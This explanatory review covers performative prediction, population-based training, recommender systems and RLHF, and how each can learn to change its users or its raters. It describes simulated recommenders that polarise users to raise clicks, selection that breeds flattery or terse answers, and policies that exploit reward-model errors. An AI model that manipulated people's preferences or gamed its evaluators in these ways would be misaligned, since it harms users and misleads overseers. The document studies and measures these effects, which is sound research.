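Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Population-based training often failed them when the population was large and the interval between copying steps was short. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to sacrifice present reward, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy it. The reward was the same throughout, and every learner's own updates remained myopic.

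### Two ways to select for the future

One explanation is that the outer loop covers more time than the inner one. Over several steps, an agent that cooperates benefits from its own earlier cooperation, so it ranks higher. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced the outer loop with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that maximised total reward over the interval. The agents still learned to cooperate, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

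Population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one, so a longer span cannot fully explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploits a correlation between present and past actions. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, which puts it in the better row of the table.

In their example, five agents all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop replaces a second agent with a copy of it. At the next step the second agent earns 1/2, because it had cooperated the step before, but the first now earns −1/2. Extending the example one more step with the reward table, both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0. Selection then starts to replace the defectors with cooperators, even though the outer loop only ever uses the reward from a single step.

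Correlation between an agent's successive actions can have a similar effect without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tried myopic Q-learning, in which an agent averages the rewards it has received for each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. If cooperation and defection were equally common at the previous step, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. But if the agent mostly repeats its previous action, most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0, while most of its defection follows defection and earns −1/2. This can bring the two averages close together.

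The agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, and in ten of thirty in a larger set. Before these runs, the researchers gave the agent one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set up the game as if it had just cooperated. Without this setup, it always learned to defect. The result shows that a myopic method can fail, but is little evidence of how often one would. It also suggests that hiding a system's effects from it can backfire, because an agent that could observe its previous action would find that defecting earned 1/2 more in either row, and would defect.

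### A toy news site and an attempted remedy

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, with loyal types arriving more often, and the recommender picks an article for the top position. The reader clicks on an article according to their interests. The loyalty of that type of reader then changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that type of article grows. Any recommender on this site will shift its readers, because the researchers built those effects in. They wanted to find out whether an outer loop would make the shifts larger.

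They ran twenty recommenders at a time and used population-based training to select for accuracy every ten steps. The recommenders became accurate sooner than with ordinary training. The mix of readers also changed faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of reader left.

A more accurate recommender might cause larger shifts just because it is better at finding what people like, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those from population-based training caused larger shifts than ordinary recommenders above 60% accuracy, but smaller shifts at low accuracy. The researchers infer that only fairly strong learners can respond to the incentive. If so, a trial with a weak model could miss a problem that appears in a stronger one. The pattern also depended on the simulation's settings.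 It appeared when all types of reader were about equally common at the start and the mix of readers changed faster than their interests. Only evidence from actual feeds can show how large such effects are among real users.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates still gives up 1/2 now, but the benefit goes to the agent that enters that copy next, which helps that competitor outrank it. For this to work, there should be more learners than steps in the interval, so that no learner returns to an earlier copy before the outer loop selects.

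Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, and it kept Q-learning agents from settling into mostly cooperating. It worked less well with only ten learners and an interval of one, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. On the news site, it did not significantly change the shifts under population-based training, and under ordinary training it mainly hindered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies of the site diverge, so a recommender that has adapted to one readership then has to serve another with different interests. The method also assumes that the copies don't affect one another, which would be hard to arrange on a social network, where people who use different versions talk to each other.

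### Performative prediction

Statisticians have a general theory of *performative* predictions, which change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that arise once people are living with that model's predictions. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average loss on data D. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of solution:

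- A model θ<sub>S</sub> is *performatively stable* if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ<sub>S</sub>)). No other model would do better on the data that θ<sub>S</sub> produces.
- A model θ<sub>O</sub> is *performatively optimal* if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)). No other model would do better on the data that the other model would itself produce.

Suppose that a forecaster publishes a number p between 0 and 1, and that the outcome y then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − p. A higher forecast makes the outcome less variable, but is further from the average outcome. The expected squared loss is

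E[(y − p)²] = p² + (1 − p).

A forecaster who retrains collects outcomes under the current p and finds the number that fits them best. The outcomes average 0 whatever p was, so retraining gives p = 0, the stable point, with a loss of 1. A process that also accounts for the forecast's effect on outcomes minimises the whole loss, p² + (1 − p). The derivative, 2p − 1, is zero at p = 1/2, where the loss is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. This optimal forecast is wrong by 1/2 on average, but its loss is lower than that of the forecast that matches the average outcome.

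*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) splits such changes in loss into *learning*, or fitting the present data, and *steering*, or moving the data somewhere more favourable. In this example, changing the forecast from 0 to 1/2 raises the loss on the old data by 1/4, and the reduction in variance then lowers the loss by 1/2.

A forecaster who only retrains will never find that improvement. But suppose a company publishes p = 0 in one city and p = 1/2 in another, and keeps the forecast with the smaller error. It will measure losses of 1 and 3/4 and choose 1/2, even if nobody suspects that the forecast affects the outcome. Comparing models after deployment therefore selects for their effects on outcomes, as the outer loop did in Krueger and colleagues' tests. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes a related route, in which developers produce powerful models without gradient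 updates, the small parameter adjustments of ordinary training. It also considers models that search among possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score.

Steering can also be subtle. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin that becomes more likely to land heads as the forecast probability of heads rises. In one example, if the forecast is 50% plus θ, the probability of heads is 70% plus a tenth of θ. Retraining settles at about 72.2%, where the forecast matches the frequency of heads. The optimal forecast is 75%, which makes heads come up 72.5% of the time. This slight exaggeration has a lower expected error because it makes the coin slightly more predictable.

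Retraining doesn't always converge, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point if εβ/γ is less than 1. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how strongly the gradient of the loss responds to the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ.

A stable model can still perform poorly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never provide evidence against it. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that such a model's loss can be far from the best achievable. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, can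 have the largest possible loss. Suppose an event always happens with exactly the probability that the forecaster announces. Every forecast is then calibrated, but announcing 50% gives an expected squared loss of 1/4, the largest possible in this case, while announcing 0% or 100% gives a loss of zero. An auditor who checked only calibration would find nothing wrong with any of these forecasts and could not tell that they were setting the event's probability.

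### Selection among language models

Language models can also alter the data that later models learn from. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) applies the theory to this case and develops ways to estimate the uncertainty that each round of retraining passes on to the next. It is harder to tell whether language models would pass Krueger and colleagues' tests. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a LessWrong post, proposes either describing the prisoner's dilemma in a prompt or fine-tuning a model on the game with myopic reinforcement learning. The first method's result might depend on how the prompt is worded. With either method, a model that cooperated might be imitating far-sighted people in its training text. The post also notes that the tests were meant for learning algorithms, whereas a pretrained language model is the product of one.

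In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection directly, so they did not have to interpret a model's motives. They ran populations of twenty agents that all used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. In each of 25 rounds, the agents solved an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for any answer. One market fined them 500 units for a wrong answer, and the other charged them one unit for each token, or fragment of text, they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt.

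The agents had no memory and received no feedback, and neither they nor the model that reworded the prompts had information about the payment rule. Averaged over ten runs of each market, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% where errors cost money and fell from 37% to 10% where tokens cost money. In the token market, average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and surviving prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". That market did not penalise correct answers, but the model needs to write out its working to get such problems right, so selecting for short outputs reduced accuracy.

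Rewording alone could have changed the prompts, so Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy there rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording may favour more careful prompts, which may explain some of the improvement in the accuracy market. The collapse in the token market went in the opposite direction, so it is better evidence for selection. The experiment involved no people, and only the prompts evolved, not the model's weights. But it shows that selection on one measure can change another that nobody selected for. If flattery is correlated with long conversations, a company that selects chatbots for long conversations might likewise get more flattery without measuring it.

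### Developers as the outer loop

Companies select among models when they decide which version to release. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, treats these decisions as part of what shapes a model, alongside the training reward. Its general principle is that training and selection favour patterns of computation that produce behaviour which gets those patterns selected. Developers who reject models that manipulate people in tests can therefore select against behaviour that training rewarded, though they may end up with models that merely do well on the tests.

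Meta's social chatbots, which let people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger talk to AI characters, are a commercial example of this outer loop. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes fifteen successive versions. In the reinforcement learning stage, Meta optimises only the next reply to a fixed stretch of earlier conversation. Nothing in that stage measures how a user changes over a week. But for each model update, Meta typically gives the new model to a random 10% of users and the current one to another 10%, then compares their engagement over seven days. It measures how regularly people use the chatbots and, among those who use them at all, how much they do so.

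Seven of the eight models that Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 did better than the baseline, by as much as 8.8% on the first measure and 19.4% on the second. The exception was version 12. On conversations from real users, Meta's reward model scored this version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, yet the amount of use fell by 2.9% in the week-long test. The developers trusted the test over the reward model. They concluded that training had overfitted the reward model and decided to keep that rate below 65% in later versions.

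They also used these tests to choose how to train, switching to a different reinforcement learning algorithm after one comparison found that it raised the regularity of use by 1.5%. This resembles the outer loop of population-based training, which keeps the settings of the best learners, although selection here acts on only eight releases rather than a population of a thousand.

Over the fifteen versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. Emoji use jumped around versions 11 and 12, until the developers changed their instructions to annotators and the mix of training data. These changes in the chatbots don't show that any version changed its users, or that a version won because it did. OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update, which the company withdrew for excessive flattery, had also looked good in user comparisons before its release. In Meta's tests, random assignment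 makes it likely that the new model caused the extra use, but it doesn't show why. Extra use on the seventh day counts the same whether people talk more because the conversation is better or because the previous six days have made it a habit.

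## Recommender systems and the preferences of their users

Social networks, video sites and news apps use recommender systems to choose what each person sees, and each of these systems forms a loop with its users. The system shows a list of items, called a *slate*, and the user picks one or scrolls past. The company logs the choice, and the log affects later slates, either immediately, because the system uses recent choices as input, or after the company retrains its model. The slate may also slightly change the user's tastes before they see the next one. The log doesn't record that change directly, only what users did with each slate.

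Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, turn this loop into a model that a computer can simulate. A person's preferences at step t are a list of numbers, u<sub>t</sub>, and each item is a list x of the same length. The item's value to the person is the product u<sub>t</sub>·x, which is large when the two lists point the same way. The person picks item x with a probability proportional to

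(share of the slate that x takes up) × e<sup>β u<sub>t</sub>·x</sup>,

where β measures how consistently the person follows their own preferences. At β = 0 they choose at random. After each choice the preferences move to u<sub>t+1</sub>, and the move depends partly on the slate. The recommender has the history of slates and choices to work from, but it never observes u.

### Ranking for the next click or for later ones

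A myopic recommender shows the items it predicts will get the best immediate reactions. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement is also rewarded for later clicks, including any that come because the user has changed. Carroll and colleagues suggest that some tastes might lead to more clicks than others because the site may have more material to suit them, or because strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones.

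X, formerly Twitter, published the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the ranking model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the language model Grok-1. It ranks posts from accounts the user follows together with posts from the rest of the platform. According to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026), the system scores posts entirely from the user's past interactions and is designed to increase reactions such as likes and reduce reactions such as blocks. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), a walkthrough of the code, dates a major update to 15 May.

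As these accounts describe it, the score is myopic, since it depends only on the predicted reaction to the post. But the loop is still closed, because today's input includes clicks that yesterday's feed affected. If the company chooses new versions by comparing how much people use the site, it may select for lasting effects on users, as the outer loop did on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site.

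Evidence about other large platforms is older. Carroll and colleagues cite research led by YouTube and Meta on reinforcement learning for recommendations, and Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote in 2023 that Facebook had begun building such methods into its systems. These companies have worked on long-horizon methods, but it is unclear how much users' feeds now depend on them.

### A simulated audience that can be moved

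Carroll and colleagues tested recommenders on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. All users start with preferences near 130°. A parameter, β, sets how reliably a user picks the item they value more. It varies around the circle, with local peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. If a slate holds equal shares of two items, one worth 1 to the user and the other worth 0, a user with β = 1 picks the better item 73% of the time, and a user with β = 4 picks it 98% of the time. A recommender can therefore get more engagement from users whose preferences lie near a peak.

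The researchers also adapted a rule from economics for how tastes change. Their simulated users drift towards preferences that suit what they expect to see. Somebody whose recommendations are full of cooking videos expects more of them and comes to like cooking, as long as this doesn't mean giving up too much enjoyment, judged by their present tastes.

A recommender trained on these users with reinforcement learning moved their preferences far from where they had started and concentrated them in one region of the circle. A myopic recommender moved preferences in the same direction, but much less. With random slates, preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

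Carroll and colleagues call the drift under random slates the *natural preference shift*. Ideally, they would compare a recommender's effect with how people would change if they had access to everything on the site and full control over their own development. Nobody can collect such data, so they use random slates instead. This is a rough substitute, because a random slate reflects what the catalogue contains. On a site where most videos are about celebrities, the "natural" shift would be towards celebrities.

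The natural shift is one of two reference points for a penalty. The other is the user's initial preferences. Together they mark out a region of changes that the designers trust not to be especially harmful, and the penalty discourages the recommender from taking people outside it. To apply the penalty, the researchers score each item the user picks three times and add the results with equal weight:

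u<sub>t</sub>·x + u<sub>0</sub>·x + u<sub>t</sub><sup>random</sup>·x.

The first term uses the person's current preferences, the second their initial preferences, and the third the preferences they would have had by now under random slates. An item that appeals only to their current preferences scores well on the first term and poorly on the other two. People's preferences can still change without penalty if the items they come to choose would also have appealed to them initially, or without the recommender.

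The table gives average totals when the researchers trained and judged the recommenders using the true rules behind the simulated users.

| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic, no penalty | Reinforcement learning, no penalty | Myopic, with penalty | Reinforcement learning, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under random slates | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
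| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning produced the most engagement and the lowest sum. Judged by its users' initial preferences, the set of choices they ended up with had a slightly negative value. The penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the penalised system was trained to maximise that same sum. The fall in engagement is more informative. It was about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which left engagement lower than under even the unpenalised myopic system. The paper calls this a slight expense, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree.

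A real company doesn't know its users' preferences or how they change. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. The network estimates a user's next preferences and uses them to predict the next choice, so it can simulate how people would respond to a recommender before it is deployed. A penalised recommender trained entirely in this simulation had a true sum of 15.52, against 3.36 for an unpenalised one. The penalty worked nearly as well with estimated users as with known ones.

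The network was less accurate when used to audit recommenders. It estimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. It still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it made the unpenalised one look much less manipulative than it was. The network also depends on a roughly correct assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues suggest using errors in predicted clicks, which a company can observe, as a warning that this assumption is wrong.

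### Learning to polarise first and please later

The simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans is smaller, and the recommender's strategy can be followed by hand. The recommender offers a user 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user has a probability of clicking on each kind. A "strong left" user, for example, starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the other two. Being offered a right-wing article makes this user more likely to click on left-wing ones later, up to a limit of 0.75. Right-wing users likewise become more likely to click on right-wing articles after being offered left-wing ones.

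The recommender counts the articles it has offered from each source and how many of them the user has clicked on. For each combination of counts, it uses Q-learning to estimate how many further clicks will follow each possible offer. Kasirzadeh and Evans wanted to know whether the best policy involved changing people, so they used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on that policy.

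The recommender was trained on five users: two left-wing, two right-wing and one centrist. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what the user liked. In the second quarter it offered mainly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on, and for the rest of the session it offered left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist, whose tastes could not be shifted by the articles it offered, got mostly centrist articles throughout. The recommender also used this strategy with four users who were not part of its training.

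Showing the strong left user right-wing articles first can increase the total number of clicks. Suppose the recommender already knows which type of user it has, and seven right-wing articles are enough to raise the user's chance of clicking a left-wing article from 0.4 to its limit of 0.75. Thirty left-wing articles would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75, or about 18. Each of the first seven articles loses 0.3 clicks and each later one gains 0.35, so the recommender makes up the loss after six left-wing articles. In a session of ten articles, starting with seven right-wing ones would reduce the total.

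Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that offers random articles for the first third of the session and then keeps to whichever source has done best. It earned a similar number of clicks. They find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy even though a less manipulative one did about as well. One could also conclude that a designer would lose few clicks by avoiding the polarising strategy. The comparison is imperfect, though, because about three of the ten random articles will come from the opposing side and polarise the user a little anyway.

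In both simulations, the researchers programmed the users to be susceptible to influence. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their polarisation rule on field research in which people's views hardened after exposure to opposing ones, but they simplified the rule heavily and chose the 0.75 limit arbitrarily. So neither simulation is evidence that real people change in these ways, or change enough for manipulation to increase the system's reward.

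The Q-learning recommender learned its three-stage plan by itself from counts of offers and clicks, with no representation of political opinion and no instruction to change anybody. The plan also looks quite different from a "filter bubble", in which a site shows people only what they already agree with. A company checking its feed for one-sidedness could have mistaken the second quarter of each session for healthy variety.

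### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Experiments can test whether feeds change real people. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on active X users in the United States, recruited through a polling company in the summer of 2023. At the time, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which lists posts from followed accounts with the newest first. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two and paid them to stay on that feed for about seven weeks. They ran the study without X's help, and 4,965 people completed it.

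Before the study, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the design contains two experiments. The first compares people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one with those who stayed on the chronological feed. The second compares people who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one with those who stayed on the algorithmic feed.

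Switching the algorithm on moved users 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of attitudes to policies and current news. This is a small shift, about enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th. People who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Partisanship did not change, and neither did *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one.

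Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by only about 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. A small sample can't explain the difference, because this part of the experiment had about three times as many people as the part that showed an effect.

To look for an explanation, Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by 2.9 percentage points and of liberal posts by 1.0. Posts by news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. People who had switched to the algorithm also began to follow more conservative activists, so even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the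 chronological feeds of people who had never switched, although this estimate comes from a small subsample.

The loop therefore continues to affect the feed after the algorithm is turned off, because the feed still depends on which accounts the user follows, and the user chose those accounts partly in response to the algorithm.

The asymmetry could also arise because people had chosen their original feeds themselves. Those who pick a chronological feed may be more easily moved by an algorithmic one, or less used to it. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after reweighting the two groups to match on age, education and similar traits, but they can't rule out differences in personality. Most of the effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

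### Smaller effects at Meta and YouTube

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known earlier experiment, run with Meta during the 2020 US election. It moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by a research centre that took part, reports that material from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8% on Facebook, while uncivil posts fell by 43%. Yet the chronological feed did not significantly change affective polarisation, polarisation on issues or political knowledge. UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) describes two companion experiments of the same length, one that removed reshared posts and one that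 showed people less from like-minded sources.

Researchers have studied YouTube's recommendations and its viewers separately. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of the site with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, people watched a first video and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four recommendations. In the slanted version, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched, and in the balanced version two did.

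The slant changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Conservatives on the slanted version chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often, and liberals chose them 6 points more often. On an opinion scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the few statistically significant effects were 0.03 for conservatives and 0.05 for moderates who had started with a conservative video, both in the same experiment. The three experiments had enough participants to detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04.

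The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory that a site leads people to ever more extreme material. People watched a fixed series of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. The growing extremity made no detectable difference. Whether moderates saw liberal or conservative videos did affect their opinions, so the experiment could detect persuasion.

If opposing recommendations hardened people's views as quickly as they do for Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated users, the balanced version should have left committed viewers more extreme than the slanted version did. Liu and colleagues found no consistent sign of this, and the one significant effect among committed viewers was in the opposite direction. But their participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, and the recommendations weren't based on anyone's personal viewing history.

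In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues studied the real site instead, using automated accounts (bots) in place of people. For each of 125 real users, four bots watched the first 60 videos in the user's recorded viewing history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history, while the other three followed YouTube's suggestions by simple rules, such as always playing the first video in the sidebar.

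On average, the bots that followed the suggestions watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the real user. The difference was largest for heavy viewers of far-right videos. When a bot with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though a few stayed on the homepage for at least 90 videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it.

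The design supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. It treats the gap between the real user's viewing and the bots' viewing as the user's own preference. But real users had already spent years on YouTube and other sites, and earlier recommendations may have helped form their tastes. The bots can measure how YouTube responds to a viewer, but they have no tastes that could change, so they can't measure how recommendations affect a viewer's tastes. The researchers also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and their results apply only to the site since 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline material.

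### What could reconcile the results

The experiments at X and Meta conflict less than their headline results suggest. The Meta study only switched the algorithm off, and doing that at X had no effect either. Both null results would be expected if early exposure to the algorithm leads people to follow accounts that they then keep following. Gauthier and colleagues add that quitting a site altogether, which also removes the followed accounts, does seem to have an effect. In a 2018 experiment, people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised.

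The length of the experiments explains less of the difference in results, since the Meta experiment lasted nearly twice as long as the one at X and found no effect. But the YouTube experiments were short, which limits what they can establish. Liu and colleagues argue that, after their null results, the burden of proof lies with people who claim that algorithms polarise. That is fair for claims that an evening of slanted videos radicalises ordinary viewers, but less convincing for effects that build up over years. However, Liu and colleagues also cite a longer experiment on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

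The platforms also differ. X has an unusual amount of political content, and in 2023 its algorithm favoured conservative posts for users of both parties. An algorithm that amplified both sides equally might harden opinions on each side without changing the average opinion.

Whether a study finds an effect can also depend on the outcome it measures. In the X study, opinions on current events changed but feelings about the parties did not, and the Meta study also found no change in such feelings. These feelings can shift when an experiment directly targets the relevant posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered people's feeds on X to show more or fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, which altered affective polarisation. The Decoder's *Study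 shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that the experiment had 1,256 participants and ran in the summer of the 2024 election campaign. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain says that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while changing the amount of animosity in it has a measurable effect, but warns against generalising from such a heated period.

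All of these experiments leave out the effects a ranking has on users by changing what people post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter's ranking, found that people felt worse about their political opponents after reading posts picked for them by the engagement-based ranking than after reading a chronological selection. It also points out that a ranking may reward people for writing divisive posts. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand users cannot detect this, because everyone's feed still draws on the same posts.

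### Influence without proof of a motive

The experiment at X is good evidence that a ranking algorithm can change what people think. None of these studies supports the further claim that the algorithm learned to do so because conservative users are more profitable.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation than the same training process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. A researcher can create that condition in a simulation by deleting the rule that lets recommendations change preferences. Gauthier and colleagues instead compared X's algorithm with a chronological feed, which shows how the algorithm affects people but not why training or design made it that way.

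Several explanations fit their results equally well. Conservative activists may simply have written posts that attracted more reactions, in which case a fully myopic ranking would promote them. The company may also have adjusted the ranking for other reasons. Gauthier and colleagues note that platform owners' preferences can matter, but they also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when it was introduced in 2016, under different owners. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more, by 0.14 standard deviations on an index of engagement. But because the experiment assigned only people's feeds and not their opinions, it can't show whether they used X more because their opinions had changed or because the feed was livelier.

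The null results also don't show that recommenders have no incentive to change people. A system may have that incentive but fail to change anyone, or it may change too few people to affect an average noticeably. The results from bots on YouTube don't rule out the incentive either, because a recommender could earn more from moderate viewers than from extreme ones, which would give it an incentive to make viewers more moderate.

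A direct test would need two recommenders trained on the same data, one rewarded for engagement that results from changes in the user and one not. Researchers would randomly assign people to them, measure whether the first changes opinions or tastes more than the second, and check whether the people who changed went on to use the site more. The second recommender could score items against the user's original preferences, as Everitt and colleagues suggest, and Carroll and colleagues' learned model could estimate those preferences. But outside researchers can usually only choose among the feeds a platform already offers or rearrange them in the browser. Training a second recommender on the platform's logs would require the platform's cooperation, and its users would have to agree to an experiment in which one version might learn to manipulate them.

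## Training on the judgements of paid raters

Outside researchers can train language models themselves and so compare what the same model learns under two different rewards. Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers pay people to judge a model's outputs and then train the model to score well on those judgements.

### From comparisons to a policy

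*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. A rater watched two one- to two-second clips of behaviour and picked the better one. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which the researchers had no reward function.

With language models, raters compare written responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

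The developers then train a *reward model*, a network that reads a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

P(A over B) = e<sup>r(A)</sup> / (e<sup>r(A)</sup> + e<sup>r(B)</sup>).

When two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the formula assumes each item has a hidden strength, which people's choices reflect imperfectly. The formula has no term for a rater's reasons, so an answer chosen because it sounds confident gains as much as one chosen because the rater checked it.

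In the last step, the developers train the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, ρ),

where ρ is the model as it was before this step. KL(π, ρ) is the average of log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] over the policy's own responses, so it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that ρ would seldom have given. The number β sets the strength of this penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) uses it to keep the policy from moving too far from the starting model.

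The policy that maximises this objective, which real training only approximates, gives each response a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · e<sup>r(x, y)/β</sup>. Suppose that the starting model answers some prompt with flattery 10% of the time and plainly 90% of the time, and that 55% of raters prefer the flattery. The gap in scores is then ln(55/45), or about 0.2. At β = 0.1, the best policy flatters 45% of the time, and at β = 0.02, more than 99% of the time. A weak preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. If instead 55% of raters prefer the plain answer, flattery falls from 10% to about 1.5% at β = 0.1.

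### Where the loop is open and where it closes

The loop through people is open while the policy trains against a fixed reward model, because no rater sees what the policy produces. The reward depends on past judgements, which the policy's outputs cannot change.

The policy can still exploit mistakes in the reward model, especially on outputs unlike any that the raters saw. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same volley endlessly. Meta's developers blamed a similar error for the failure of version 12 of their chatbot.

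Fresh comparisons can correct such mistakes, because a rater who sees an endless volley can reject it. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to continue during training. But this closes the loop through the raters, who then judge outputs that their earlier judgements helped to produce. New comparisons therefore reinforce any mistakes that the raters miss. If they never look up citations, for example, the second round will contain more citations, some of them false, and the raters will approve of those too.

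Over repeated rounds, the outputs can also change the raters. Suppose a wine judge gives higher marks to wine from heavy bottles. A producer who switches to heavier glass *exploits an existing error* in the judge's marking. But if a year of tasting sweet wines makes the judge prefer sweeter wine, the wines have *changed the evaluator*. One could tell the two apart by giving the judge a wine from last year's competition and checking whether the mark is different.

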